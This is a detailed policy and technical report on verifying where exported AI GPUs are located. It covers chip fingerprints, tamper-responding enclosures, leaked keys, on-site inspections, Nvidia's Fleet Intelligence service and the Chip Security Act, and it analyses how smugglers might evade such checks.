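A timed signature cannot reveal that somebody has copied the device key. Researchers have proposed identifying the chip by its physical irregularities, erasing the key when someone opens the chip, looking for signs that a copy is in use, and sending an inspector. Most of these defences address premise 2, that the key exists in only one chip, and each has its own weakness.

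### Keys and fingerprints from the silicon

Manufacturing variations make every chip slightly different from others of the same design. A physically unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit that turns these variations into a secret. In an arbiter PUF, for example, two signals race along paths designed to be identical, and tiny variations in the wires and transistors determine which arrives first.

A chip with a PUF stores no key in its fuses, so a microscope can't find one there while the power is off. But the chip has to reconstruct the secret before using it. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that the secret then travels along wires and sits in registers, where an attacker might read it with a microprobe or a laser. The laser attack by Krachenfels and colleagues read the same kind of working copy. A PUF therefore gives premise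 2 much less support when an attacker can examine the chip while it is running than when the attacker can only examine it while it is off.

A fingerprint measured by software needs no special circuit. In *DRAWNAPART*, Laor, Mehanna and colleagues (2022) ran graphics tasks from a web page and timed particular parts of the graphics processor. The timings distinguished processors of the same model, but they varied from run to run, so a verifier has to look for a close match instead of an exact one. According to *CPU-Auth* (2026), a proposal for authenticating computers in a similar way, hardware fingerprints are less secure than a dedicated key-storing component but cheaper and easier to use on a large scale. They also work on existing GPU models, which is an advantage for location checks.

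### A race inside the GPU

Tee and Happel base their fingerprint on the order in which the H200's 132 streaming multiprocessors, the units that do its calculations, reach a shared counter. One thread in each unit waits for a set delay, then reads the counter and adds one to it, so the number it reads gives its place in the order. The list of places after many rounds is the fingerprint. The lists differ between GPUs, but Tee and Happel developed the program largely by trial and error and do not explain the differences in detail.

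To prevent replay, the landmark sends a seed, a random number that determines which threads compete and how long they wait. Before the GPU goes on sale, the verifier runs the program with many seeds and stores the results. Each later check uses a different one of these seeds.

Tee and Happel ran each of two seeds ten times on each of 24 rented H200s, for 480 runs. For each GPU and seed, they treated eight runs as the stored record and two as later checks. The record closest to a later check belonged to the right GPU 98.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 97.3% to 99.5%). When they used the better of the two checks, this rose to 100% (98.5% to 100%).

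The test measured how often the program picked the right GPU out of 24. In a location check, the verifier has to decide whether an answer matches the record of one particular GPU. Even a decoy's answer has a closest match among the records, so the verifier needs a cut-off for how close the match must be. Runs on the same GPU occasionally differed widely, so a strict cut-off would reject some honest GPUs. If 1.2% of honest checks failed, daily checks on 10,000 GPUs would produce 120 false alarms a day.

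The stored results must also be kept secret, because anyone who copied them could answer the corresponding seeds from an ordinary computer. Two governments therefore could not share the records without each being able to impersonate the other's chips. Registration would also occupy each GPU for almost 12 hours before sale, assuming one new seed a day for five years (1,825 seeds) and eight runs of each.

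### What 2.9 seconds does to the distance limit

Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, and the landmark's clock runs throughout. If the verifier made no allowance for the computation, the chip could be anywhere within 290,000 kilometres, three-quarters of the way to the Moon. The verifier therefore has to subtract the expected run time, and any error in that figure affects the radius:

| Run finishes early by | Share of 2.9 seconds | Distance this could hide, at fibre speed |
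|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 0.03% | 100 km |
| 10 ms | 0.3% | 1,000 km |
| 26 ms | 0.9% | 2,600 km, about the distance from Singapore to Shenzhen |
| 200 ms | 6.9% | 20,000 km, the farthest point on Earth |

Overclocking (running a chip above its normal speed) might gain the 0.9% needed to hide a GPU in Shenzhen. Natural variation in run time causes a similar problem. If honest runs took between 2.90 and 2.95 seconds, the verifier would have to subtract the shorter time, and the circle around a slower honest GPU would be up to 5,000 kilometres too large. Tee and Happel recognise both risks but do not report how much the run time varied.

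Distance bounding keeps slow signing out of the timed exchange, but it would not help with a fingerprint, because the quick reply would contain nothing that only the GPU could produce. A computer in Singapore could send the quick reply, and the GPU in Shenzhen could supply the fingerprint a few seconds later.

The fingerprint therefore strengthens premise 2 but weakens premise 5, that the round-trip time limits the distance. It could still be useful alongside a signature, because an owner with a cloned key would have to keep the real GPU connected and ready to interrupt its work whenever a seed arrived. The owner could not sell the GPU to a buyer in China without keeping that access.

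### Maps of memory delays

Alpay and Alpay identify a GPU by how long each streaming multiprocessor takes to fetch data from different parts of memory, which depends on the route across the chip. They mapped these delays 358 times over six hours on an RTX 5090, a consumer Blackwell card, running at full load. The typical delay for a multiprocessor varied by only 0.09 clock cycles.

Alpay and Alpay also report that a classifier distinguished an RTX 5090 GPU, which has 170 multiprocessors, from an RTX PRO 6000, which has 188, with 100% accuracy. They acknowledge that comparing two different products does not show that the method can separate two chips of the same model.

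Alpay and Başaran (2026) made that comparison with two L40 cards in *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40*. The average delays were almost identical, at 277.5 and 277.8 cycles, but the patterns across the two chips had a correlation of only 0.63. A classifier again told the cards apart every time. This is better evidence that individual cards can be identified, although it comes from only two cards, which were running different drivers.

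A map that hardly changes helps identify an honest owner's GPU, but a dishonest owner can easily copy it. Alpay and Alpay argue that their fingerprint protects against relays, because a stand-in machine cannot reproduce the registered GPU's map. This holds only if the stand-in reports its real measurements. An owner who controls the machine could return a recorded map, or send the measuring program to the real GPU elsewhere. Their certificate includes a hash of the measurements, which exposes later changes but not measurements that were false from the start.

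The L40 results suggest that an owner might not need to record the whole map. The map has 36,352 entries, one for each combination of 142 multiprocessors and 256 memory locations. Two numbers per multiprocessor and two per location, about 800 in all, reproduce 98% of the variation. Alpay and Başaran use this to describe the chip's layout, not to propose an attack. But if a verifier tried to prevent replay by asking for a different part of the map each time, the owner could calculate most of the answers.

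### Scale, ageing and simulation

Twenty-four GPUs form 276 pairs, and 100,000 form about 5 billion. Most of those pairs would be irrelevant, because the verifier compares each answer with one GPU's record. But an owner with thousands of GPUs could search them for one similar enough to a missing GPU to pass the check.

None of the three fingerprint studies covers ageing over a GPU's working life. The longest stability test lasted six hours, but a data centre may use a GPU for years, through restarts, repairs and temperature changes. Tee and Happel suggest recording fingerprints under several conditions or modelling how they drift. If the verifier instead let owners submit new fingerprints as their GPUs aged, an owner could submit a different GPU's fingerprint.

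Simulation may be the hardest problem to rule out. The owner has the GPU and the program, and can collect as many answers as they want and build a model from them. Working through all 4.3 billion possible 32-bit seeds would take one GPU about 395 years, but a good model might need only a small sample. Tee and Happel recommend repeatedly trying to break the method, preferably using Nvidia's knowledge of the hardware.

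They also propose keeping several fingerprinting programs in reserve, so that the verifier can switch to another if an owner learns to imitate one. The verifier would have to write these programs and run them on every GPU before sale, because otherwise it would have no trustworthy record to compare later results with. Each program would also stop being secret the first time the verifier used it.

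### Enclosures that erase the key

A chip can also store a key but destroy it when someone tries to extract it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing an AI chip in an enclosure with a small processor that can check and sign claims about the chip's use. If sensors detect tampering, a separate circuit wipes the secrets on both the processor and the AI chip, including the signing key. Keeping that circuit separate prevents anyone from triggering it remotely. It could also be designed to permanently disable the AI chip.

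Petrie and Aarne describe how the sensors might work. A fine conductor runs around the enclosure, and cutting it changes its resistance or capacitance. Other sensors detect lasers, radiation, voltage faults and sudden temperature changes. A battery keeps the sensors working when the power is off, since an attacker could otherwise disable them by unplugging the machine.

An enclosure could do without the battery by deriving its key from the electrical properties of the mesh in its walls, which makes the enclosure a PUF. Breaking the mesh would change the key. But deriving the key can take seconds, while active sensors respond in milliseconds, so this design might not react in time to every attack.

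If the enclosure works, it protects premise 2 from attacks that use microscopes and probes, and premise 3, that the chip runs the expected firmware, from attacks that use voltage faults. It would not stop a software attack like the one on AMD's Milan processors, or help if someone had copied the secret at the factory.

The smuggler's loss from triggering the sensors depends on how the enclosure responds. If it only erases the key, the GPU still works but can no longer answer location checks. If it disables the GPU, the smuggler loses hardware worth about $30,000.

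Petrie and Aarne think a cheaper enclosure that only shows signs of tampering is enough for verification, because an owner could hardly open many devices without someone noticing. But someone has to examine the devices to notice, and a verifier cannot examine a GPU that has been smuggled to Shenzhen. A tamper-evident enclosure is therefore of little use for location checks unless the verifier can get the GPU back.

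#### Comparison with certified security modules

Small security modules that protect cryptographic keys have used tamper-responding enclosures for decades. Level 4, the highest rating in the American FIPS 140 standard, requires the strongest physical protection. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with that rating, sold by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken these devices, although researchers have broken an older IBM module.

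Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat even the best current enclosures, but they find the cost per device hard to estimate. That cost is crucial for a location scheme, because an attack that costs $100,000 per enclosure might be worthwhile to get a bank's secrets but would make little sense for smuggling one $30,000 GPU.

A GPU is also harder to enclose than a small module because it can produce up to 1,200 watts of heat. Air cooling requires openings, which Petrie and Aarne suggest filling with metal foam to keep tools from passing straight through. With liquid cooling, a closed loop inside the enclosure could pass heat through the wall to another loop outside.

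A location scheme could use a smaller enclosure than one designed to protect AI models. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which adapts US government security controls to AI, requires tamper protection for the computing cores as well as the root of trust, because the cores handle unencrypted data. A location scheme might only need to protect the part that holds the key and produces the timed reply, provided nobody could detach that part from the GPU.

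#### Repairs and false alarms

A sealed enclosure should stay closed for security, which makes repairs difficult. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs in which operators replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a sealed rack of 72 GPUs has a 28% chance of at least one failure in a year and an 80% chance over five years. The owner could install spare GPUs and leave the failed ones in place. Sealing each GPU separately would limit the effect of a failure but would require closer integration with the chip's design.

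False alarms can also erase the keys of GPUs that nobody has tampered with. If one enclosure in 1,000 did this each year, an owner with 100,000 GPUs would have 100 that the verifier could no longer identify. The verifier could not issue new keys on request, because a smuggler could report a false alarm for a GPU that had left the country, so somebody would have to visit each one. If the enclosures also disabled the GPUs, the owner would lose about $3 million of hardware a year.

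Enclosures would also be slow to deploy. Petrie and Aarne estimate that, from when the manufacturer began serious work, a protection system built into the chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace unprotected chips in frontier AI development. Adding enclosures to existing GPUs would be faster, but these enclosures might be easier for an attacker to separate from the chip.

### After a key has leaked

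If the same identity answers from two distant places within too short a time for the chip to have moved between them, somebody has copied its key. Suppose landmarks in Singapore and Dubai each receive a one-millisecond reply signed with the same GPU's key, five minutes apart. No GPU could travel the more than 5,000 kilometres between the cities in that time, so at least two machines must hold the key. The replies show that premise 2 is false, but not which machine is the real GPU.

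A careful smuggler can prevent this by letting only the copy in Singapore answer, since the real GPU in Shenzhen does not need to contact a landmark. A duplicate is more likely to appear through someone else's mistake, such as a later buyer who does not know the GPU's history checking it through Nvidia's attestation service. Nvidia could then find the duplicate by comparing the service's records with the location checks. But a key could have been copied even if Nvidia found no duplicates.

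Petrie and Aarne suggest that each chip regularly send a signal confirming that its enclosure is intact, so that the verifier can investigate when the signals stop. This works if the enclosure erases the key before anyone copies it, but an attacker who copies the key first can keep sending the signal.

Once the verifier knows that a key has leaked, revoking the key stops the copy from passing further checks. Revocation does not recover the GPU, and it can also disqualify honest owners, whether a thief copied one owner's key or a flaw exposed the keys of every GPU of the same model.

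Regular firmware updates can limit the damage from a leak that nobody has noticed. Petrie and colleagues propose that the processor in the enclosure install an update at set intervals, such as every three months, or block the AI chip from working. If the signing key comes from DICE, each update also replaces the key. A copied key would then work for three months at most, provided the verifier rejected the old firmware version after the update. However, a copy of the device secret would remain useful.

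Once a factory secret is stolen, none of these measures can make it secret again. The verifier also cannot safely assign the GPU a new identity over the network, because the thief can produce the same proof of being the real GPU and might request the new identity first. Somebody therefore has to see which machine receives the new key.

### When the operator vouches for the machine

*TEE Anchor*, a response to attacks such as TEE.fail, lets the organisation that runs a server vouch for it:

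1. The organisation reads the CPU's unique identifier from its attestation report or the maker's certificate.
2. It signs a certificate for that identifier under its own root certificate.
3. A verifier checks the CPU's report in the usual way, then checks that its identifier matches the organisation's certificate.

An attacker who has extracted a key from another server fails the third step, because the CPU maker's certificate ties the stolen key to that server's identifier. The extra check took about five milliseconds on Intel systems. The organisation can also revoke its certificate as soon as it discovers a problem, without waiting for Intel or AMD.

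This gives a bank that rents servers from a reputable cloud company useful evidence that its data is on a guarded machine. But the threat model excludes anyone with physical access to the organisation's own servers, and those are the people a location check must guard against. A shell company could certify its servers in Singapore and ship them to Shenzhen, and the certificates would still be valid. The method also covers only CPUs, so it would not show that a particular GPU was still attached.

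Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements have the same weakness because the owner signs them. As an alternative, AMD supplies special attestation keys to registered cloud providers. These keys add AMD's judgement of the provider but do not show where the provider keeps the machine.

An endorsement is more trustworthy if it comes from someone with nothing to gain from moving the chips, such as a landlord who rents data-centre space to the chips' owner. The Proof of Cloud Alliance comes closer to this. Its members keep a shared register that links CPU identifiers to physical places. A new entry needs a majority vote and supporting evidence, such as a visit by members or a tamper-evident radio tag. This is slower and more expensive than *TEE Anchor*, but the owner cannot approve a machine alone.

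### Inspecting a running GPU

An inspector on site can see where a GPU is without inferring its location from a response time, so premises 5 and 6 no longer matter. Scher and Thiergart say physical inspections could begin immediately if governments granted access. Inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections as highly effective but would reserve them for high-risk exports because inspections take so much labour.

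The inspectors have to prepare for deception about people as well as machines. Avellar and Grunewald recommend getting the inventory, the rack plan and the names of the company's representatives in advance. In the Super Micro case, one of the defendants allegedly posed as an assistant from the data centre's local law firm.

Attesting a powered-on GPU with its network disconnected exposes a copied sticker or a relay, but not a dummy that contains a cloned key. An inspector could detect a crude dummy by giving it a calculation that only a powerful GPU can finish in time. The inspector would need a fingerprint to compare with the original record to detect another genuine GPU that uses the cloned key.

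The 2.9 seconds that Tee and Happel's program takes don't matter during an inspection, because the inspector already knows where the machine is. Fingerprints may therefore become useful in inspections sooner than in remote checks, which Tee and Happel designed theirs for. A leaked identity could also be replaced safely during an inspection, if the GPU can generate and store a key independent of its factory secret. Current GPUs may not be able to do this.

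A video inspection costs less than a visit, but software can now generate false video in real time. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the auditor make unpredictable requests, such as asking staff to open a particular rack or hold up a code. A dummy that can fool a visitor can also fool a camera, so the auditor should still ask for a signature from the GPU.

### Asking for the GPU back

Avellar and Grunewald also propose that owners send selected GPUs to inspectors. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces US export controls, would choose serial numbers at random from a register. The owner would have 24 to 48 hours to ship those GPUs to a US embassy, consulate or commercial office. BIS could lend replacements from a reserve. It might start the inspections in Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

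Avellar and Grunewald argue that the short deadline helps confirm that a GPU was already in the country. Meeting the deadline is weak evidence for a single GPU, because a direct flight from Shenzhen to Singapore takes about four hours and a smuggler could probably retrieve one GPU in time. Requiring an established courier, as they suggest, would not help much if somebody carried the GPU to Singapore first and handed it to the courier there. Retrieving 100 GPUs from running servers and getting them through customs would be much harder. BIS would therefore learn more by requesting 100 GPUs at once than by spreading the same number over a year.

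When a GPU arrives, staff need to test its key, and preferably its fingerprint, as well as read its serial number. They could also have a laboratory examine it for signs that somebody opened the package to reach the key. A tamper-evident enclosure would make such signs easier to find. But if the enclosure surrounds a whole rack, the owner cannot return one GPU without breaking the seal.

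## Location checks in use: Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence and the Chip Security Act

Inspectors can visit or recall only a small share of exported GPUs. For the rest, the US government will depend largely on software that the owners run themselves. One such program, Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, already runs on more than 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as an optional service for finding overheated, faulty or idle GPUs, and now also offers it as a way to show auditors where chips are. Congress is close to requiring location checks on exported AI chips.

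### The agent and the GPU's signature

The operator of a data centre installs a program, called an agent, on each server. According to Nvidia's *Architecture*, data passes from the GPU through its driver and management software to the agent, which adds readings from the rest of the server and sends everything to Nvidia's cloud service. By default, the agent sends health data every minute and a hardware inventory every hour. It can't change the GPU's settings, and Nvidia publishes the agent's source code so that customers can check what it collects.

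The operator controls the agent. According to NVIDIA's *Usage*, the operator enrols a server with a token from its Nvidia account and can later withdraw the server or have the agent write its data to local files instead. These options are sensible for a monitoring tool, but in a location check they let the party being checked control the reporting software.

On the Blackwell generation and its successor, Vera Rubin, the agent also collects attestation reports. It obtains a nonce from Nvidia and submits the GPU's signed report to Nvidia's attestation service. Nvidia's *Configuration* lists a default interval of 24 hours, which the operator can shorten to five minutes. The operator can also switch attestation off, so an audit rule based on Fleet Intelligence would have to specify the settings as well as the software.

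Hopper GPUs can join the service, but only without attestation, according to Nvidia's *RPM Installation*. Nvidia's attestation service has accepted reports from the H100, a Hopper GPU, since 2023, so the restriction comes from Fleet Intelligence and not from the chips. Even on Blackwell, Fleet Intelligence supports attestation only for systems that are not in confidential-computing mode.

This leaves out many of the chips already smuggled. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes an investigation by C4ADS, a non-profit research group, which traced $13.4 million of Nvidia GPUs along regional trade routes between 2022 and 2025. They were A100s, H100s and models based on the AD102 chip, all older than Blackwell, so Fleet Intelligence would not request a signature from any of them.

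### Where the recorded location comes from

The service estimates a GPU's location from the communication delay to Nvidia's servers and is reportedly about as accurate as looking up an IP address, according to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, which relays a Reuters report. Nvidia confirmed to the technology site Wccftech that the software indicates which country a chip is operating in (*NVIDIA software service tracks GPU location*).

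Nvidia's technical documentation does not explain how this works. The agent's list of monitoring components includes temperature, power, memory and networking, but not location or delay to a known server. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes mention measuring the delay of data sent from the agent to Nvidia, but only to monitor performance and find faults.

**The documents therefore do not establish whether the GPU signs the timed reply or the host's software sends it.** For Hopper GPUs, the host's software is much more likely to send it, because the agent collects no signed report from them. For Blackwell, Nvidia could time the exchange in which the GPU signs a nonce, but it has not said that it does.

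The difference matters even with an honest operator, because the agent can send its traffic through a proxy, an intermediate computer that many companies use to control outgoing connections. If Nvidia timed only the network connection, it would measure the distance to the proxy, which might be in another country. Waiting for a reply signed by the GPU would also include the travel time between the proxy and the GPU.

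Nvidia records a site in two ways. Each server can belong to a "compute zone", which represents a region or data centre. The operator names the zone in the agent's settings, and users can edit its GPS coordinates, according to NVIDIA's *Grouping and Tagging*. A person therefore types in the zone's location, just as an administrator writes a tag into a server's TPM.

Nvidia's *Get inventory report* also describes a record for each machine that includes its city, country, latitude, longitude and public IP address. The release notes list the machine's location and the zone's location as separate fields, so the two could differ. Nvidia does not state whether it works out the machine's location from response times, looks it up from the IP address or copies it from the zone.

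The same record includes attestation results, such as whether the GPU's signature is valid and whether its report contains the right nonce. A reader may therefore see a verified GPU listed with a Singapore address, even though the GPU did not sign that address.

Nvidia can sign the whole inventory report for a regulator or auditor. According to NVIDIA's *Reports*, the signature proves that Fleet Intelligence produced the file and that nobody has altered it since. If an operator in Shenzhen assigned a Hopper server to a zone called Singapore and sent its traffic through a computer in Singapore, the signed report could show a Singapore zone, a Singapore IP address and a genuine Nvidia signature. The machine's own location field might reveal the deception, depending on how Nvidia fills it in. An auditor would need to know that method before treating the report as evidence of location.

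### Fleet Intelligence and the six premises

The answer differs between GPU generations, and between the attestation report and the location estimate.

| Premise | Blackwell and Vera Rubin | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The device key signed the answer | Met for the attestation report; undisclosed for the location reply | Unmet |
| 2. The key exists in one chip only | Assumed | Unmet, because the service checks no device key |
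| 3. The chip is running the expected firmware | Met when the GPU attests | Unmet; the host reports the versions |
| 4. The chip answered after the challenge | Met for the attestation report; undisclosed for the location reply | Unmet for the chip; undisclosed for the host |
| 5. The round-trip time limits the distance | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| 6. The landmark is honest and in its recorded place | Undisclosed; Nvidia runs the servers | Undisclosed; Nvidia runs the servers |

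For the first premise, the signature on a Blackwell GPU's daily report proves that the holder of the GPU's device key took part. It does not rule out a relay unless someone times the response.

*Premise 2, a single copy of the key.* Fleet Intelligence relies on Nvidia's protection of the key inside the GPU. Nobody has publicly broken that protection for these models. Nvidia does not describe any check for the same GPU identity appearing on two servers. For Hopper, the service identifies each GPU by numbers that the host's software reads and passes on, and these numbers are easy to copy.

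Premise 3 concerns the firmware. The attestation covers the GPU's firmware but not the agent. Publishing the agent's source code lets an honest operator inspect it, but also makes it easier for a dishonest one to alter. An altered agent is a serious problem if the agent itself answers the timed challenge, but would not be one if the GPU signed everything the location check relies on.

Premise 4 requires a fresh answer. Nvidia supplies the nonce for the attestation report, so an old report would fail. A location estimate based on ordinary network traffic might not use a nonce.

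*Premise 5, the distance.* Nvidia has not published the signal speed it assumes, the allowance it makes for processing or the rule it uses to convert a delay into a country. Without that rule, an auditor can't tell whether a fast private line would defeat the estimate. The comparison with IP address lookup describes how accurate the estimates are but doesn't give a maximum distance.

*Premise 6, the landmark.* Nvidia operates the servers that would act as landmarks, but has not disclosed where they are or how many it uses for each estimate.

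Nvidia could close much of the gap on newer GPUs without changing the chips. It already sends a nonce and receives a signed report. It would also have to send the nonce from a server near the claimed site, time the GPU's response there, and measure the shortest time each GPU model needs to produce a report. Hopper would first need the attestation feature that Fleet Intelligence now omits.

### From an optional tool to a supplier's condition

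In its first announcement, Nvidia described Fleet Intelligence as an opt-in service that customers install themselves. Nvidia made it generally available for free in May 2026; TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) dates Nvidia's technical description to 11 May. Early users included Lambda and IREN, two companies that rent out computing power.

In early November, Bloomberg reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia would have to enrol to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. That status brings public endorsement and preferred access to chips. Tom's Hardware noted that Nvidia had not clarified whether existing partners would have to enrol to keep it.

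On 30 November 2026, Nvidia extended the requirement to cloud providers outside the United States that specialise in AI computing ("neoclouds"). The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance* reports that these providers will have to give more information about the location of their products for US government audits. Nvidia also promised to visit customers' sites after delivery to check that the chips were still there.

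The requirement's scope, timing and enforcement remain unclear. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that it applies to "some" overseas providers. TecnoAndroid notes that Nvidia did not give a timetable or say how location would be verified during an audit, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* says the company disclosed no enforcement procedure or penalties. It is also unclear whether a provider that installed the agent and then switched off attestation would comply.

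It is also unclear who will see the data. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the tool does not by default require customers to share locations with Nvidia or the US government. A Nvidia spokesperson had said earlier that regulators who wanted data would contact users directly. Yet Nvidia's cloud service produces the inventory report, which includes each machine's location and IP address, so the assurance seems to concern who may look at the data and not where it is stored. The assurance will mean less for audited neoclouds than it did when the service was voluntary.

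Assuming a round price of $30,000 each, the 100,000 GPUs would be worth about $3 billion. By comparison, C4ADS linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to one Singaporean company, Megaspeed, according to Tom's Hardware. US and Singaporean authorities are investigating Megaspeed over suspected diversion, which it denies. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says Nvidia has counted every one of its GPUs there. Nvidia has not published how many of the 100,000 are abroad or how many can attest.

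The condition also works best on established neoclouds that want to buy next year's GPUs. C4ADS found that restricted chips also travelled through shell companies and purchases for research projects, and those buyers are not neoclouds. A dealer who plans to resell a shipment within weeks would be unlikely to apply for partner status.

Even so, the service can give investigators a list of the chips that should be reporting, which they often lack. The inventory report records when each machine enrolled and when somebody removed it. Since version 1.7, an operator can have the service automatically remove machines that haven't reported for a long time, but they still appear in the reports. An auditor could ask why 200 servers stopped reporting in the same week and demand to see them. Such a check depends less on the accuracy of the location estimate.

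A correct location would not show who was using the GPUs. The Commerce Department's new rules on remote access, which took effect on 19 November according to TecnoAndroid, deal with that separately. Nvidia has said it will apply them worldwide.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

Nvidia can withdraw or weaken a condition that it set itself. The Chip Security Act would make location verification a legal requirement, and it would apply to other makers' export-controlled chips as well. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* sets out its main provisions, from a release by the House select committee on China:

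- The Commerce Department would have to put location verification in place for advanced AI chips.
- Chipmakers would have to report credible information that their products had been diverted.
- The department would have to study further safeguards against misuse, theft and unauthorised transfer.

The version of the bill that senators introduced in May 2025 allowed software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanisms, and asked for techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" when the law took effect. Either an agent on the host or a GPU that signed a timed challenge could fit that wording, since the bill does not prescribe landmarks or signed replies. How much the law achieved would therefore depend on the Commerce Department's rules. If the department accepted any software that reported a country, a company could comply with a system that met none of the premises for a Hopper GPU.

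The same version gave the department 180 days to impose the requirement. New hardware takes years to reach the market, so if the final law keeps that deadline, chipmakers will have to use what is already in the chips, together with new firmware and servers to act as landmarks. The 2025 text also applied to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. A GPU already installed abroad would not need a location check until it was lawfully re-exported or transferred. Smugglers would not report such a move, so it would not trigger a check.

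The duty to report may change Nvidia's behaviour more quickly. The company has argued that it obeys the law as written and that officials are responsible for identifying suspicious buyers, according to Infobae. The Act would require Nvidia to tell the government about any credible sign that a GPU was in the wrong country. Fleet Intelligence could produce many such signs, including false alarms caused by proxies or poor connections. The department would have to decide how strong a sign must be before Nvidia has to report it, or it could receive thousands of reports about badly configured networks.

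The bill is not yet law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026, the same month as the Super Micro indictment. By November the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, along with two other measures on chip exports. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported at the time that the Trump administration had discussed the measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them.

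On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to include all three bills in the final text of the defence bill. Eastland reports that the three bills had changed little, and that the White House usually lobbies for its own changes at this stage. Both chambers still have to pass the defence bill and the president has to sign it. Congress has passed one every year for half a century, so the Chip Security Act has a much better chance than it would alone.

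### Supporters and objectors

The bill's House sponsors are Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat. John Moolenaar, who chairs the select committee on China, argues that Chinese AI still relies heavily on American technology and on illicit purchases of it. His committee concluded that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips to develop its model. If that is right, export controls that rely on paperwork have failed in an important case, and even an imperfect location check could make it more expensive to divert chips in the future.

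On 3 December, the Senate Banking Committee questioned Huang about Nvidia's compliance with export controls. Before he appeared, Senator Elizabeth Warren said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". "Tagged" suggests something attached to the chip that reports its position, which is more than a timed challenge can provide.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade body, objects that the requirements are unproven, which is partly right. Fleet Intelligence shows that a chipmaker can deploy monitoring software on 100,000 GPUs, and developers have built a prototype that times signed responses from H100s. But nobody has published a large test in which owners with money and physical access tried to defeat such a system. Supporters can fairly reply that a check aimed at ordinary smugglers doesn't have to withstand an attack by a state, and that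 the industry could run such a test. A mandate that began with published trials, including attempts to defeat the checks, would address much of the objection without waiting for perfect hardware.

Nvidia's objection has been to control over the chip after sale. In its first announcement of Fleet Intelligence, it repeated that its GPUs have no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. The service fits that position because the agent is ordinary software on the server and can only read data. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* notes that if Nvidia discovered smuggled GPUs in China through the service, it could not switch them off. The Act's location requirement would not require Nvidia to add that ability. The study of further safeguards might lead to such a requirement if the Commerce Department recommended disabling stolen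 or diverted chips as a result.

On 31 July 2025, before Fleet Intelligence existed, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a less powerful GPU made for the Chinese market. The internet regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors, and no public evidence has shown that the H20 had one.

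A location check does not need a backdoor, because signing a nonce gives the landmark's operator no way to read the owner's data or stop the chip. However, Nvidia can't easily prove that there is no backdoor in firmware that outsiders can't read. Publishing the agent's code lets outsiders inspect the software on the host, but not what runs on the GPU's own security processors.

Foreign governments have reason to be wary of Fleet Intelligence because it sends so much information to an American company. A location check needs only a nonce, a signature and a response time, but the agent can also report how busy each GPU is, how much power it draws, which errors it has had and what software the server runs. The operator can leave some of this out, but months of reports could still reveal a good deal about a country's AI capacity. A government might reasonably allow signed replies to a landmark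 but refuse to share the other data.
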